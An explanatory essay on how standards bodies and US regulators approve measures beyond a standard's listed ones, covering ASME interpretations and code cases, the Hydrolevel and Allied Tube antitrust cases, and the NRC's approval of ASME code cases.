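# How regulators and standards bodies approve new measures without amending the standard

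## What it means to add a permitted measure without amending the standard

Safety rules often list the measures that satisfy them and allow for others. Suppose a rule requires pharmacies to secure their medicine cabinets with a deadbolt, a lever lock or a combination lock, "or another lock approved by the committee". A manufacturer submits a fourth kind, an electronic lock opened by fingerprint. The committee examines and approves it. Pharmacies may now fit the electronic lock, although the wording of the rule has not changed.

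The practice is common and has no settled name. The closing phrase of the lock rule is an open-ended allowance, meaning a clause that admits measures the standard does not list if they meet a stated test or a named body approves them. The committee's decision is an item-limited approval, because it covers one described measure and does not change the standard's text. Regulators and private organisations do much the same for pressure vessels, nuclear plants, parental consent on websites, refrigerants, aircraft, securities and green buildings. The European Union's AI Act also contains an open-ended allowance, which raises the question of whether the practice would suit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that build them.

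### From clause to codification

Details differ a great deal from field to field, but the same steps keep coming back.

1. Somebody writes the clause. Without the words "or another lock approved by the committee", the committee could add nothing, and the maker would have to ask for a new rule. A clause can name a test ("of equal protection"), a decider ("approved by the committee") or both.
2. The maker applies. It describes the lock and hands over evidence, such as drawings, test results or a record of use elsewhere. The description matters, because the approval will reach no further than the thing described.
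3. The committee picks a comparator. Under an equivalence test the new lock must protect at least as well as something else, and the committee has to settle what: the best lock on the list, the worst, or the average. It also has to settle which properties count. The electronic lock might resist a crowbar better than the lever lock and then fail in a power cut, which none of the listed locks can do.
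4. The committee decides. It approves, refuses or asks for more evidence.
5. It attaches conditions. Pharmacies may use the lock indoors only, say, and with a backup battery that they test every year.
6. It publishes the decision, with or without its reasons. Some bodies tell only the applicant.
7. Other people try to rely on the approval. A second pharmacy buys the same lock, and a rival maker sells a near copy. How far either may lean on the first decision is its precedent effect. Some approvals open a product to everyone and some protect only the applicant.
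8. The committee codifies the approval or withdraws it. After a few good years it may write the fourth lock into the list, which is codification. If thieves learn to fool the fingerprint reader, it may take the approval back. An approval can also sit for decades with neither happening.

### Who writes the rules, and when they bind

The lock rule could come from a standards body or a government agency. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi define a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. They take this definition from ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards organisations. Here, "standard" also covers a list of permitted measures that a government agency writes into its own regulations, since the same questions arise about it.

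A standards body is an organisation that produces such documents, usually through committees of engineers, company representatives and other outside experts. It cannot compel anyone to follow them. A pharmacy follows a private lock standard because its customers, insurers or contracts require it, or because the list seems sensible. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the procedures of many standards bodies and approves individual documents as American National Standards. There are about 14,000 of these, according to ANSI's *ASD Compliance Webinar 2025* (2025), and accredited bodies also publish standards that are not American National Standards.

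A regulator is a public authority that draws its power from a legislature. Garvey (2017) explains in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* that a US agency's rules have the force of law if the agency stays within the powers Congress delegated and follows the required procedure.

A regulator can make a standards body's document legally binding through incorporation by reference. The agency refers to the document in its own regulation instead of copying out hundreds of pages, and following the document becomes a legal duty. Bremer (2013) calls the practice little known but frequently used. Roberts and Ziosi say it appeals to regulators because they get the standards bodies' technical expertise without having to recreate complex specifications.

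In the US, the mechanism rests on a legal fiction. Bremer notes that an agency can give a regulation legal effect only by publishing it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, for codification in the Code of Federal Regulations. A statute treats outside material as if the agency had published it there, if the material is "reasonably available to the class of persons affected" and the Director of the Federal Register approves. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires an agency seeking that approval to send in its final rule with a written request and make sure a copy of the standard is on file.

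When the Office of the Federal Register amended its rules in 2014, it declined to define "reasonably available", a refusal that gave The Regulatory Review's *We Decline to Define ‘Reasonably Available’* its title. The Office keeps the official copy of each incorporated standard but does not distribute copies. Its *Incorporation by Reference in the CFR* directs readers to the standards organisation or the agency instead, so a pharmacist may have to ask a private body for the text of a legally binding standard on locks.

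Incorporation also puts two bodies in charge of one list. If the lock committee is private and a regulator has incorporated its standard, the committee can approve the fourth lock, but a pharmacy that fits it may still be breaking the law until the regulator also accepts it. *Standards Inquiries, Interpretations and Cases* (2024), a set of training slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), says much the same about the society's code cases, which are published alternatives to the rules of its engineering codes. It says users should wait until the purchaser or the local authorities accept a case before using it.

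### The full amendment procedure

If the rule had no open-ended allowance, the maker of the fourth lock would need to get the list changed. The U.S. Code gives any interested person the right to petition a federal agency to amend a rule. An agency that agrees must generally use the same procedure it used to issue the rule. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) cites the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* for this requirement.

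For most rules that procedure is notice and comment, which the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 outlines. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register that cites its legal authority and gives either the terms of the proposal or a description of the issues. Anyone interested may send in data, views or arguments. The agency considers them, adopts a final text with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, and normally publishes the result at least 30 days before it takes effect.

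On paper this is not long. Most of the delay comes from what courts, presidents and Congress have built on top of it:

- The agency has to answer every significant comment. Garvey quotes one appeals court's definition, under which a comment is significant if it raises relevant points and would, if adopted, require a change in the proposal. The concise statement has tended to swell into a lengthy preamble as a result.
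- A 1993 executive order asks for a comment period of at least 60 days in most cases. Under the same order agencies send significant rules to a White House office for review, once as a proposal and again in final form. For an economically significant rule, the Congressional Research Service (2021) adds, the agency must also carry out a cost-benefit analysis and ensure that the benefits justify the costs.
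- Congress has routinely added further steps through other statutes, some for single agencies and some for the whole government, according to ACUS's *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies work.
- Opponents can challenge the final rule in court, so the agency has to build a record that will survive a judge's reading.

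Agencies have a faster procedure for changes they expect nobody to oppose. In direct final rulemaking, the agency announces that a rule will take effect on a set date unless it receives an adverse comment, which a rival lock maker could easily submit. Garvey explains that a single such comment forces the agency to withdraw the rule and, if it still wants the rule, go back to ordinary notice and comment.

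At a standards body, the equivalent is a consensus revision. Somebody drafts new text, a committee that balances the interested groups votes on it, outsiders can review it, and the committee tries to resolve objections. Here the time goes into getting people to agree. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, say an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Some of the experts thought that efforts to include more people had slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions a committee had almost settled. ISO and IEC have quicker routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow compared with the pace of AI development, and they think the lighter scrutiny risks corporate capture.

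People often call all of this "formal rulemaking", as we do here. In US law, the term means only rulemaking through a trial-type hearing, with evidence, cross-examination and a presiding official. The Supreme Court held in United States v. Florida East Coast Railway (1973) that an agency must hold such a hearing only where a statute specifically requires one "on the record", and few statutes do. Lawyers call notice and comment "informal rulemaking".

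An approval for a single lock can often avoid these burdens because US law treats it as adjudication rather than rulemaking. Rulemaking sets policy for future conduct, usually for people in general. Adjudication determines the rights and liabilities of particular parties, and it includes licensing decisions. The Act prescribes virtually no procedures for informal adjudication, which ACUS describes as by far the most prevalent form of government action. But the Act defines a rule as a statement of "general or particular applicability", so an agency's decision about one company's product can also be a rule.

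### Four answers that look alike

Officials can respond to the lock maker in four ways. People easily confuse them, partly because the outcome for the pharmacist is much the same each time. The cabinet has an unusual arrangement on it, and no inspector objects.

The maker might ask whether a fingerprint lock already counts as a "combination lock". The answer would be an interpretation, an official reading of existing words that, strictly speaking, adds no new requirement or permission. ASME committees may not use an interpretation to approve or endorse any item or proprietary device. They also may not state anything that the published text cannot support unless they have first approved a matching revision. The distinction is less clear at federal agencies. Interpretive rules need no notice and comment and lack the force of law, but ACUS warned in a 1976 recommendation that they are sometimes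 barely distinguishable from rules that require notice and comment.

When the committee approves an alternative, by contrast, everyone agrees that the electronic lock is not on the list, and the committee permits it under the open-ended allowance. The duty to lock the cabinet is unchanged, but the pharmacy has another way to meet it.

A waiver excuses someone from the duty. For example, a hospital pharmacy behind a guarded door might ask to leave its cabinet unlocked. ACUS's *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) uses "waiver" where Congress has expressly authorised an agency to excuse a party from a legal requirement, and "exemption" where that authority is only implicit. It notes that agencies use both words in various senses, and here "waiver" covers both. In practice, a waiver can closely resemble an approved alternative. If the agency excuses the hospital on condition that it keeps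 the guard, it has more or less accepted the guard in place of the lock. The legal power the agency invoked may be the only way to tell whether it granted a waiver or approved an alternative.

Finally, an official might tell the pharmacy in writing that it may fit the lock and that the agency will take no action. This is a promise not to enforce. The lock still breaks the rule, and the pharmacy relies on the agency not to enforce it. ACUS distinguishes waivers and exemptions, which excuse a party in advance, from an agency's choice not to bring a case after a violation has occurred. A promise not to enforce announces that choice early but doesn't change the law, so a court, another agency or a private plaintiff may not treat it as binding.

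### Three criteria for comparing approvals

Predictability is how well an applicant can tell beforehand what evidence a body will want, how long the decision will take and what it will probably be. Legal theorists usually hold that precise rules provide more of it than open-ended ones. Legitimacy is the extent to which the decision comes from a body with the authority to make it, through a procedure that the people affected can see, take part in and challenge. Flexibility is how easily and quickly the set of permitted measures can grow or shrink as technology and evidence change.

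## The American Society of Mechanical Engineers: interpretations, code cases and the Hydrolevel lawsuit

ASME writes the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, which contains rules for building boilers and other vessels that hold steam, gas or liquid under pressure. The society is a private non-profit, and volunteers from industry and government do much of its work. By 1982, forty-six US states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted the Code. That year the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp*, a case about a letter that one of those volunteers wrote.

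A company whose product the Code does not clearly cover can ask ASME for an interpretation of the existing text or for a code case, which permits something new, such as an unlisted alloy. Neither revises the Code. ASME published its first code case in 1916 as an "Interpretation Case" and adopted the present name in about 1974, according to Jay Cameron, an engineer on two ASME committees, in *The ASME Code Process for a Code Case* (Valve Magazine, 2016).

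### Interpretations

Anyone may send in a question. The committee's secretary, a member of ASME's staff, checks it and can send it back for rewording, because the committee has to be able to answer yes or no. The committee can also reword the question. The chair then assigns it to a smaller group or to the whole committee. Once they have approved an answer, ASME sends the inquirer a signed letter with the question, the reply, the relevant edition of the standard and notice of the right to appeal. It also posts the answer in an online database.

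A committee may not use an interpretation to endorse any item or proprietary device or to give consulting advice. It also may not use one to explain why the standard is written as it is, unless the explanation went through the consensus process together with the text.

ASME lets three kinds of group approve an interpretation. Two of these are the consensus committee, whose members also vote on the text of the standard, and the subcommittee responsible for the relevant part. At a meeting of either group, two-thirds of the members present must have no objection, and they must make up more than half of the group's full membership. The same rules apply to a written ballot, except that the two-thirds is a share of those who vote.

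That second requirement is stricter than the one it replaced. Under the procedures in ASME (2015), a ballot passed if at least half the members voted and two-thirds of those voting did not object. Ten people on a committee of 30 could therefore approve an interpretation, whereas today it takes at least 16.

The third kind of group is a special committee of five or more people, including the staff secretary. The chair of the standards committee or subcommittee picks them from the existing members, and no single interest, such as manufacturers or insurers, may hold a majority. Everyone, including the secretary, must vote "no objection". If one member objects and the others can't resolve the objection, the question goes to the full committee or the subcommittee. A joint committee on nuclear risk standards prefers this route for its interpretations, according to its operating guide, which the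 American Nuclear Society (ANS) has posted.

ASME has a separate form, the intent interpretation, for wording that is contradictory or wrong. If, for example, one paragraph puts a valve above the waterline and another puts it below, the existing text can't settle the question. An intent interpretation tells users what the committee meant, but it may not change a requirement or create a new one. Before issuing it, the committee must approve a revision that corrects the standard's wording and supports the answer. This prevents a committee from claiming that it always meant something it never approved by vote.

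### Code cases

ASME may issue a code case when someone urgently needs to use a revision that has passed but not yet appeared in a new edition, when a manufacturer wants to use a new material or process, or when the committee wants experience with an alternative rule before writing it into the Code. Cameron calls a case a "try before you buy" product and says the vast majority involve new materials.

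Case 2930 concerns parts made by hot isostatic pressing, in which a manufacturer fills a mould with metal powder and applies heat and gas pressure from all sides until the powder becomes solid. Such parts are neither castings nor forgings in the usual sense, and makers of power boilers needed permission to use them. The question in the case's title is, in effect, whether boiler makers may use such parts if they conform to A988, a specification published by the standards body ASTM.

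According to ASME's *Code Cases* page, a request for a case must include a statement of need, background information and an explanation of why it is urgent. It must also confirm that the equipment will carry ASME's stamp, unless the request falls under the section on welding qualifications. ASME also asks applicants to write the proposed case as a question and a reply, so they produce the first draft. Cameron adds that the committee may demand a complete set of test data for a brand new material. An applicant with a published specification, such as A988, can at least describe the product in agreed terms.

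The case then goes through many committees, a process one of Cameron's colleagues called a "multi-headed hydra". Much of the negotiation happens at quarterly gatherings called Code Weeks, where several committees meet at the same time and an applicant may have to run between rooms. A case can get through in two months, though Cameron thinks that highly unlikely. About a year is typical, and some cases take several years. Powder-metal cases for power boilers were in development when he wrote in 2016. ASME's supervisory board for pressure technology approved Case 2930 on 24 August 2018, according to the index in the fourth supplement to the 2019 edition of ASME's *Code Cases*. If Case 2930 was among those Cameron had in mind, it took more than two years.

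A case needs the approval of both the consensus committee and the supervisory board, which confirms that the committee followed its procedures. Under an ASME guide (2010), committees should handle cases like changes to the standard, with three exceptions: they skip the usual step for starting a project, do not announce the draft in ANSI's national bulletin, and do not submit the result to ANSI for approval.

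ASME's own public review still applies. Under the 2010 guide, cases took effect as soon as the board approved them, but according to the 2024 training slides, the public review must also be complete. Under the 2015 procedures for changes to a standard, the drafters must try to resolve each negative comment and reply to its author in writing. Unresolved objections go to the consensus committee, whose members may then change their votes. According to ASME's *Contact Committees* page, all ASME meetings are free and open to the public.

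The same people vote on a code case as would vote on a revision, so a competitor on the committee can oppose it just as easily. A code case mostly saves the applicant the wait for the next edition of the Code. ASME revises the Code every two years, but it issues new and revised cases in seven supplements over the same period.

The reply in a code case gives permission with conditions. Using the case is optional, but anyone who uses it must follow its conditions as if they were part of the Code, and the manufacturer records its use in the equipment's data report. The permission is open to all. Titles in the index typically give an alloy's composition or a public specification and name no company, so a rival that can make the same material may also use the case. The precedent effect described in the lock example is therefore about as wide as it could be, provided that the purchaser and the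 local authorities accept the case. For nuclear plants, the US nuclear regulator decides separately which cases it will accept.

The index showed no revision or annulment of Case 2930 by January 2020, but Case 2702, for a nickel alloy with chromium and cobalt, reached its sixth revision that month. Cases with neighbouring numbers date from the second half of 2011, so the committee had probably revised Case 2702 about every 16 months. ASME can publish a revised case with any supplement, which makes it easier to tighten or loosen conditions in response to experience than if it had to wait for the two-year Code cycle.

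A case is supposed to end when the committee either incorporates it, which is ASME's word for codification, or annuls it. Cameron therefore describes all cases as temporary, although ASME's website says they "do not expire". Both statements are fair. No expiry date forces the committee to act, and it often doesn't. Cameron counted more than 400 boiler and pressure vessel cases and more than 250 nuclear ones awaiting incorporation in 2016, and said that ASME was adding cases faster than it incorporated them. A case from May 1983, on heat treatment of boiler piping, was still in the index in 2020. ASME approved another case on 30 December 2018 and annulled it on 1 January 2020, one of ten annulments that took effect that day. The index gives no reasons, so a reader can't tell from it which of the ten had moved into the Code and which the committee had dropped.

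Some cases look more like waivers than alternatives. Case 2731 exempts some hand-fired boilers from the requirement for a fusible plug, a safety device that melts if the boiler overheats. Case 2640 postpones manufacturers' deadline for complying with a rule. ASME uses the same form and the same votes for these cases as for a case on a new alloy.

### The letter of April 1971

Interpretations can't permit anything new, but one helped to drive a product off the market in the Hydrolevel affair.

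A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. The Code therefore required each boiler to have a device that automatically cuts off the fuel when the water "falls to the lowest visible part of the water gage glass", the window that shows the water level. McDonnell & Miller, a Chicago company, had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. Its device was a float that dropped with the water and tripped a switch.

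In the mid-1960s a newcomer, Hydrolevel Corporation, began to sell a different design that used a fixed probe in the side of the boiler. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so its surface repeatedly dips below the probe for a moment even when there is plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short delay so that these dips wouldn't shut the boiler down. The delay was safe as long as the probe sat high enough for the fuel to stop before the water reached the bottom of the glass.

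Early in 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer of McDonnell & Miller, switched to Hydrolevel. McDonnell & Miller was well placed to respond because one of its vice presidents, John James, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted and interpreted the rules for heating boilers. He had played a leading part in writing the passage on fuel cutoffs, according to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), a teaching case from Texas A&M University. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. The conglomerate ITT owned a controlling interest in Hartford and bought McDonnell & Miller within the year.

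James, Hardin and Eugene Mitchell, McDonnell & Miller's vice president for sales, met over dinner at the Drake Hotel in Chicago in early April. They decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay would satisfy the Code. James and Hardin worked on the draft together and worded it to get a negative answer. The letter went out on 12 April under Mitchell's name and did not mention Hydrolevel.

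W. Bradford Hoyt, the secretary of the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Committee, received thousands of such inquiries a year. He followed routine and passed this one to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee. The procedures allowed a chairman to answer alone if he treated the answer as an "unofficial communication". Hardin did so, replying to a question he had helped to write. Hoyt signed the reply on 29 April without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery.

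According to the reply, a cutoff must operate "immediately and positively" when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the glass, and with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level in the meantime. The appeals court later pointed out that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a probe set high enough allows for the delay. Hardin had not mentioned the probe's position.

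McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to inform customers that Hydrolevel's device did not meet the Code. Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and obtained the text from ASME in February 1972. On 23 March, Hydrolevel's president demanded that ASME send a correction to everyone who might have received the letter.

The subcommittee took up the complaint on 4 May. By then James had succeeded Hardin as its chairman. According to the Texas A&M case, he stayed out of the discussion, but the next day he reported the subcommittee's recommendation to the main committee and suggested a paragraph for the reply. ASME answered Hydrolevel on 9 June. The committee now stated that the Code did not prohibit time delays, and it also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier answer. The letter ended with James's paragraph, which warned that any delay must end before the water drops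 out of sight.

This was right on the engineering but did little good as a correction, and buyers continued to resist Hydrolevel. Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, wrote in 2011 that the damage was done by then because many potential clients still believed the device violated the Code.

The *Wall Street Journal* described Hydrolevel's troubles in July 1974, and ASME's Professional Practice Committee opened an investigation. The committee found that all the society's officials had acted properly, and it praised James for being forthright. It never learned that he had helped to write the original inquiry. His role became public in March 1975, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, at salvage value.

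### Who answers for an interpretation

McDonnell & Miller and Hartford settled for about $725,000 and $75,000. ASME went to trial because its officials believed that the society had gained nothing from the scheme and should not pay for the actions of volunteers who had served their own employers. The trial judge told the jury to hold ASME liable only if it had ratified the volunteers' actions or if they had acted in its interests. The jury still found ASME liable. The court tripled the damages, as antitrust law provides, and entered a judgment of about $7.5 million.

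The appeals court upheld liability on the broader ground of apparent authority, and in May 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three. An organisation gives someone apparent authority when it leads outsiders to believe that he acts on its behalf. Under general principles of agency law, the organisation is then liable for what he does in that role, even if he acts only for himself. A railway, for example, had to pay when an employee defrauded a customer with a forged shipping document. Hardin had apparent authority because answering questions about the Code was part of a subcommittee chairman's work.

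It remained to show that this rule suited antitrust law, which exists to protect competition. Justice Blackmun's majority opinion rests mainly on incentives:

- If ASME were liable only for conduct it had ratified, it could escape by knowing as little as possible about what its committees did.
- If it were liable only when its agents meant to benefit the society, the rule would miss the harm. A false statement about a product hurts a competitor just as much whatever the speaker's motive, because buyers trust ASME's name.
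- Only ASME can change its procedures for everyone who speaks on its behalf, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to do so.

ASME argued that it was a non-profit society, but the majority replied that it still benefited from its codes through fees, prestige and influence. The majority did limit its ruling, noting that nobody in the case was challenging "a good-faith interpretation" with reasonable support in health or safety. A committee that gives an honest but unwelcome answer would be in a much stronger position than Hardin was.

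Chief Justice Burger voted with the majority but thought the broad rule unnecessary, because the jury had already found ASME liable under the narrow one. Justice Powell, dissenting with two others, objected to the broad rule. ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and one fraudulent answer had exposed it to a judgment that would destroy many such organisations. The companies that gained from the fraud had paid far less. Powell saw no way for a loosely organised body of volunteers to protect itself, and suggested that ASME might stop answering questions.

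ASME has kept answering requests for interpretation. It had also changed its procedures before the Court ruled, as the majority noted, which counts against Powell's claim that it could not protect itself. His point about fairness is stronger. After a second trial on damages, the parties settled for $4.75 million, according to the Texas A&M case study, several times what the two companies had paid in total.

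### How ASME tightened its process

After the Hydrolevel affair, ASME began publishing its written inquiries and replies, which had previously stayed between the inquirer and the committee. Publication also helped catch honest errors, and in a few instances ASME printed technical corrections after a review of the replies.

*ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* lists several other changes. At least five people, up from two, had to review each interpretation before release. Letters carried a printed notice that the reply might change if new information came in and that anyone who found it unfair could appeal. Staff and volunteers had to sign a pledge to follow conflict-of-interest guidelines. Every council, committee and subcommittee had to review its own work every two years, including whether it had served the public interest.

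The Hydrolevel case helps explain the present rules on interpretations. Hardin could no longer answer alone. His "unofficial" reply would now be an informal response, which under the 2015 procedures must not be sent on ASME's interpretation letterhead and should state that it is one person's opinion. His second paragraph, which made general remarks on the hazards of time delays, would probably violate the ban on consulting advice. Hydrolevel could have found the letter in a public database within weeks instead of hearing about it from a lost customer.

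The appeals procedure has also improved since 1972, when Hydrolevel's complaint went to a subcommittee whose chairman worked for its competitor. Any company may now appeal any committee action, and the disputed item is normally put on hold until the hearing. Before the hearing, ASME sends the parties a list of the people who will decide, so they can object to anyone with a conflict of interest.

Other parts of the scheme might still work today. The ban on endorsing or approving a device doesn't help much against a question that doesn't name one. Mitchell's letter asked about time delays in general, though only one newcomer's product was at stake. A chairman in Hardin's position could still appoint the special committee of five, but all five, including a member of ASME's staff, would have to agree. Signed pledges don't stop people who are willing to break them. James concealed his role from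 ASME's investigators for months, and a disclosure rule wouldn't have exposed him unless somebody had asked.

Money also affects who takes part. The 2010 guide requires each committee member to have support available for travel and time. Anyone may attend a meeting, but membership is easier for people whose employers will pay for it, and those employers may expect something in return. A McDonnell & Miller executive described such a return in 1973, when he recommended in writing that the company keep James on. He credited much of the company's success to James's skill in "influencing the various code making bodies" and called this a planned strategy. He was referring to how the Code was written as well as how it was interpreted.

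### Packing a consensus vote

In the Hydrolevel affair, ASME let one man decide, but a full vote in the open might not have protected the newcomer either. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the newcomer had lost a full vote.

The National Fire Protection Association is a private body whose members include manufacturers, unions, insurers, firefighters and officials. It publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments routinely adopt into law. The code permitted steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in a building. Indian Head made plastic conduit and proposed that the association add it to the code. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority of the members attending the 1980 annual meeting.

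Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members whose only job was to vote against plastic. The proposal failed. Indian Head appealed to the association's board and lost, so plastic conduit stayed out of the 1981 edition.

Indian Head sued, and a jury found Allied Tube liable. The trial judge set the verdict aside under a doctrine that protects people who lobby the government, even for measures that would harm their competitors. Allied Tube argued that influencing the electrical code is a way of influencing legislation because so many governments copy the code into law. The appeals court disagreed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its decision with two justices dissenting. The majority held that a private association whose members have a financial interest in excluding rivals is not a legislature, however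 often legislatures adopt its work. Allied Tube had literally complied with the association's rules, but that alone was no defense. A standard can help competition only if the process has safeguards against members who stand to gain from restraining it.

The two schemes had the same aim, but the steel companies' took more effort. McDonnell & Miller needed a dinner, a letter and the help of a subcommittee chairman, and hardly anyone knew for nearly four years. The steel companies had to recruit a crowd and bring it to a meeting, where the result was plain to everybody, including their victim, Indian Head. A full procedure makes capture harder to carry out and harder to hide, but it may also make the result harder to reverse. ASME could withdraw a bad interpretation with another letter, and more or less did so within three months of the complaint, whereas Indian Head would have had to win another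 vote.

The details of a procedure matter as much as the number of people who take part. The fire association let anyone who joined and turned up decide the question by simple majority, after its own experts had approved the proposal. ASME's supervisory board appoints a fixed membership to each consensus committee. On safety codes, no single interest group may supply more than a third of the members unless the other groups and the board agree. Steel makers could not pack such a committee by signing up their sales agents the month before a vote. They could still come to dominate it slowly through members who, like James, serve for years and know the subject better than anyone else.

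Antitrust law offered a remedy in both cases, but a late one. The Supreme Court ruled for Hydrolevel eleven years after Hardin's letter, when the company had already gone out of business. Both suits also came from manufacturers that incumbents had kept out. If a committee approved a dangerous product, the applicant would have no complaint, and its competitors might prefer to ask for the same approval. The boiler's users would be at risk, but they probably wouldn't know about the decision until something went wrong.

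## The US nuclear regulator's approval of engineering code cases

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, incorporates ASME's boiler code and a second ASME code, on operation and maintenance, by reference into section 50.55a of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.55a). The provisions that this section mandates bind plant owners, so an owner who followed a code case with only ASME's approval would be breaking federal law.

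Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff sit on ASME's committees and vote on code cases there, according to the agency's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register. The agency therefore already knows most cases when they arrive, but it decides independently whether to accept them. It maintains that ASME's process addresses the same issues as an NRC safety evaluation. The second review is still more than a formality, since the NRC has attached conditions to many cases that ASME's committees had passed.

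### How the staff sort code cases

NRC staff review each new or revised case and judge it acceptable, acceptable with conditions, or unacceptable. They publish the results in regulatory guides, a numbered series of documents that mostly give advice on how to comply with NRC rules.

| Regulatory Guide | Code cases it lists | Part of the regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | Design, fabrication and materials: accepted, some with conditions | Yes |
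| 1.147 | Inspection and repair of plants in service: accepted, some with conditions | Yes |
| 1.192 | Operation and maintenance: accepted, some with conditions | Yes |
| 1.193 | Cases from either code that the NRC has not approved for general use | No |
| 1.262 (new in 2025) | All of the above subjects: accepted without conditions | Yes |

An owner may use an accepted case without asking the NRC, but must follow all of it. NRC conditions normally apply in addition to any that ASME wrote into the case. Guide 1.193 can stay outside the regulation because a refusal changes nobody's duties, since the ordinary code provision continues to apply.

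The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explained in a proposed rule, *Incorporation by Reference of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure* (2004), that without the middle category it would have to refuse any case with a flaw, and owners would then apply for permission plant by plant. The savings from a new list are modest. For the list that took effect in April 2022, the NRC's *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Code Cases* (2022) put them at $7.38 million before discounting, a third of which went to the NRC itself.

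Code Case N-847, from the 2022 list, is a conditioned case. It relies on an analysis of weld residual stress, the stress that remains in the metal after a weld cools. Engineers estimate this stress with a computer model that divides the weld into many small elements. The NRC accepted the case on condition that users validate the method with a procedure from one of its own technical reports, NUREG-2228. Validation matters because a model with poor assumptions can make a weld look safer than it is, and the model's results would not show the error. Because the condition made the report compulsory, the agency also had to incorporate the report into the regulation.

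Staff can also discover late that a case needs a condition, sometimes because its wording may allow uses they did not have in mind. A draft guide in 2004 listed Cases N-416-3 and N-504-2 as acceptable without conditions. Then a plant owner proposed to use N-416-3 in a way the staff had not anticipated, and ASME took up a revision of N-504-2. The NRC decided that both cases needed conditions and said it would add them unless public comments showed that its technical reasons were wrong or the conditions unjustified.

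One reason ASME revises a case is to address a condition the NRC has imposed. It probably revised the case on underwater welding for this reason. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2020) includes underwater welding among the 22 subjects it covers in assessing that year's conditioned cases. By 2025 the case had reached its sixth revision, N-516-6, which the NRC accepted without conditions.

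### The footnote problem

Until 2003, the NRC updated its list of accepted code cases without amending the regulation. A footnote to 10 CFR 50.55a referred in general terms to the regulatory guides, so the set of permitted measures changed whenever the staff revised a guide.

The NRC concluded that this did not meet the notice-and-comment requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. It stated this in a single sentence in 2004, but the problem is fairly clear. The NRC used the guides to determine which alternatives to a binding code every US plant could use. A new edition of a guide therefore had much the same effect as a new rule, but the public had no guaranteed chance to comment on it as a proposed rule.

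In July 2003 the NRC began to incorporate the guides by reference. An incorporation covers one fixed version of a document, so each new list now needs its own rulemaking, even if it changes little in the regulation's text. The amendment that the NRC proposed in August 2004 consisted mainly of changing "Revision 32" to "Revision 33" for one guide and "Revision 13" to "Revision 14" for another. The agency published a proposal, took comments for eleven weeks and prepared a regulatory analysis to make these changes.

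Despite the footnote problem, a US agency can sometimes approve a new measure without rulemaking. The NRC still does so for single plants, as described below, and an approval for one named applicant looks like adjudication. The footnote problem arose because the NRC's lists applied to the whole industry and so looked like rules.

For a later set of guides, notice and comment drew ten submissions, three from private citizens and the rest from utilities and industry groups. The NRC identified 42 distinct comments in them, according to *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers' Code Cases* (2014). ASME itself commented on 14 code cases, although it had already approved them and NRC staff had voted on its committees.

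One of the private citizens complained that the proposal dealt with outdated documents, since it still referred to the first revision of Case N-729 when ASME had already approved the fourth. The agency replied that plants were still using the older documents, and that if it removed them from the list, owners would have to stop using them on the day the rule took effect. This is a fair answer, but it also shows that the agency's list can lag well behind ASME's.

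### How long a case waits

Case N-939 concerns repairs to above-ground polyethylene pipes. In a letter dated 18 October 2024, ASME asked the NRC to deal with this case and one other. The NRC's acceptance took effect on 26 January 2026, a little over 15 months later. ASME may not have voted on the day of the letter, so this interval only approximates the gap between the two approvals. About eleven months passed before the NRC published anything about the case in the Federal Register, and the public stage took the other four.

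The NRC normally gathers the code cases from a series of ASME supplements and approves them together. It included N-939 early because ASME had asked. ASME published N-939 in the sixth supplement to its 2023 edition, but the rule that covered it otherwise stopped at the third.

Case N-859 took longer to approve. ASME published it in the fifth supplement to the 2015 edition of the boiler code, so no later than about the middle of 2017, when the next edition came out. The NRC accepted it without conditions, but the acceptance did not take effect until 4 April 2022, more than four and a half years later. The same rule covered 18 supplements, going back to the start of the 2015 edition. Handling cases in batches saves the staff work, but it delays approval of the earliest cases until the latest ones are ready.

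ASME's own approval typically takes about a year, so for N-859 the second approval probably took several times as long as the first.

Removing a case from the list is slow too. Sometimes ASME revises or annuls a case because it finds that an equation is wrong or that an inspection method can't detect a newly discovered kind of damage. The NRC then has to amend its regulation to withdraw its approval. In the meantime, it tells owners that they should not start using the old version.

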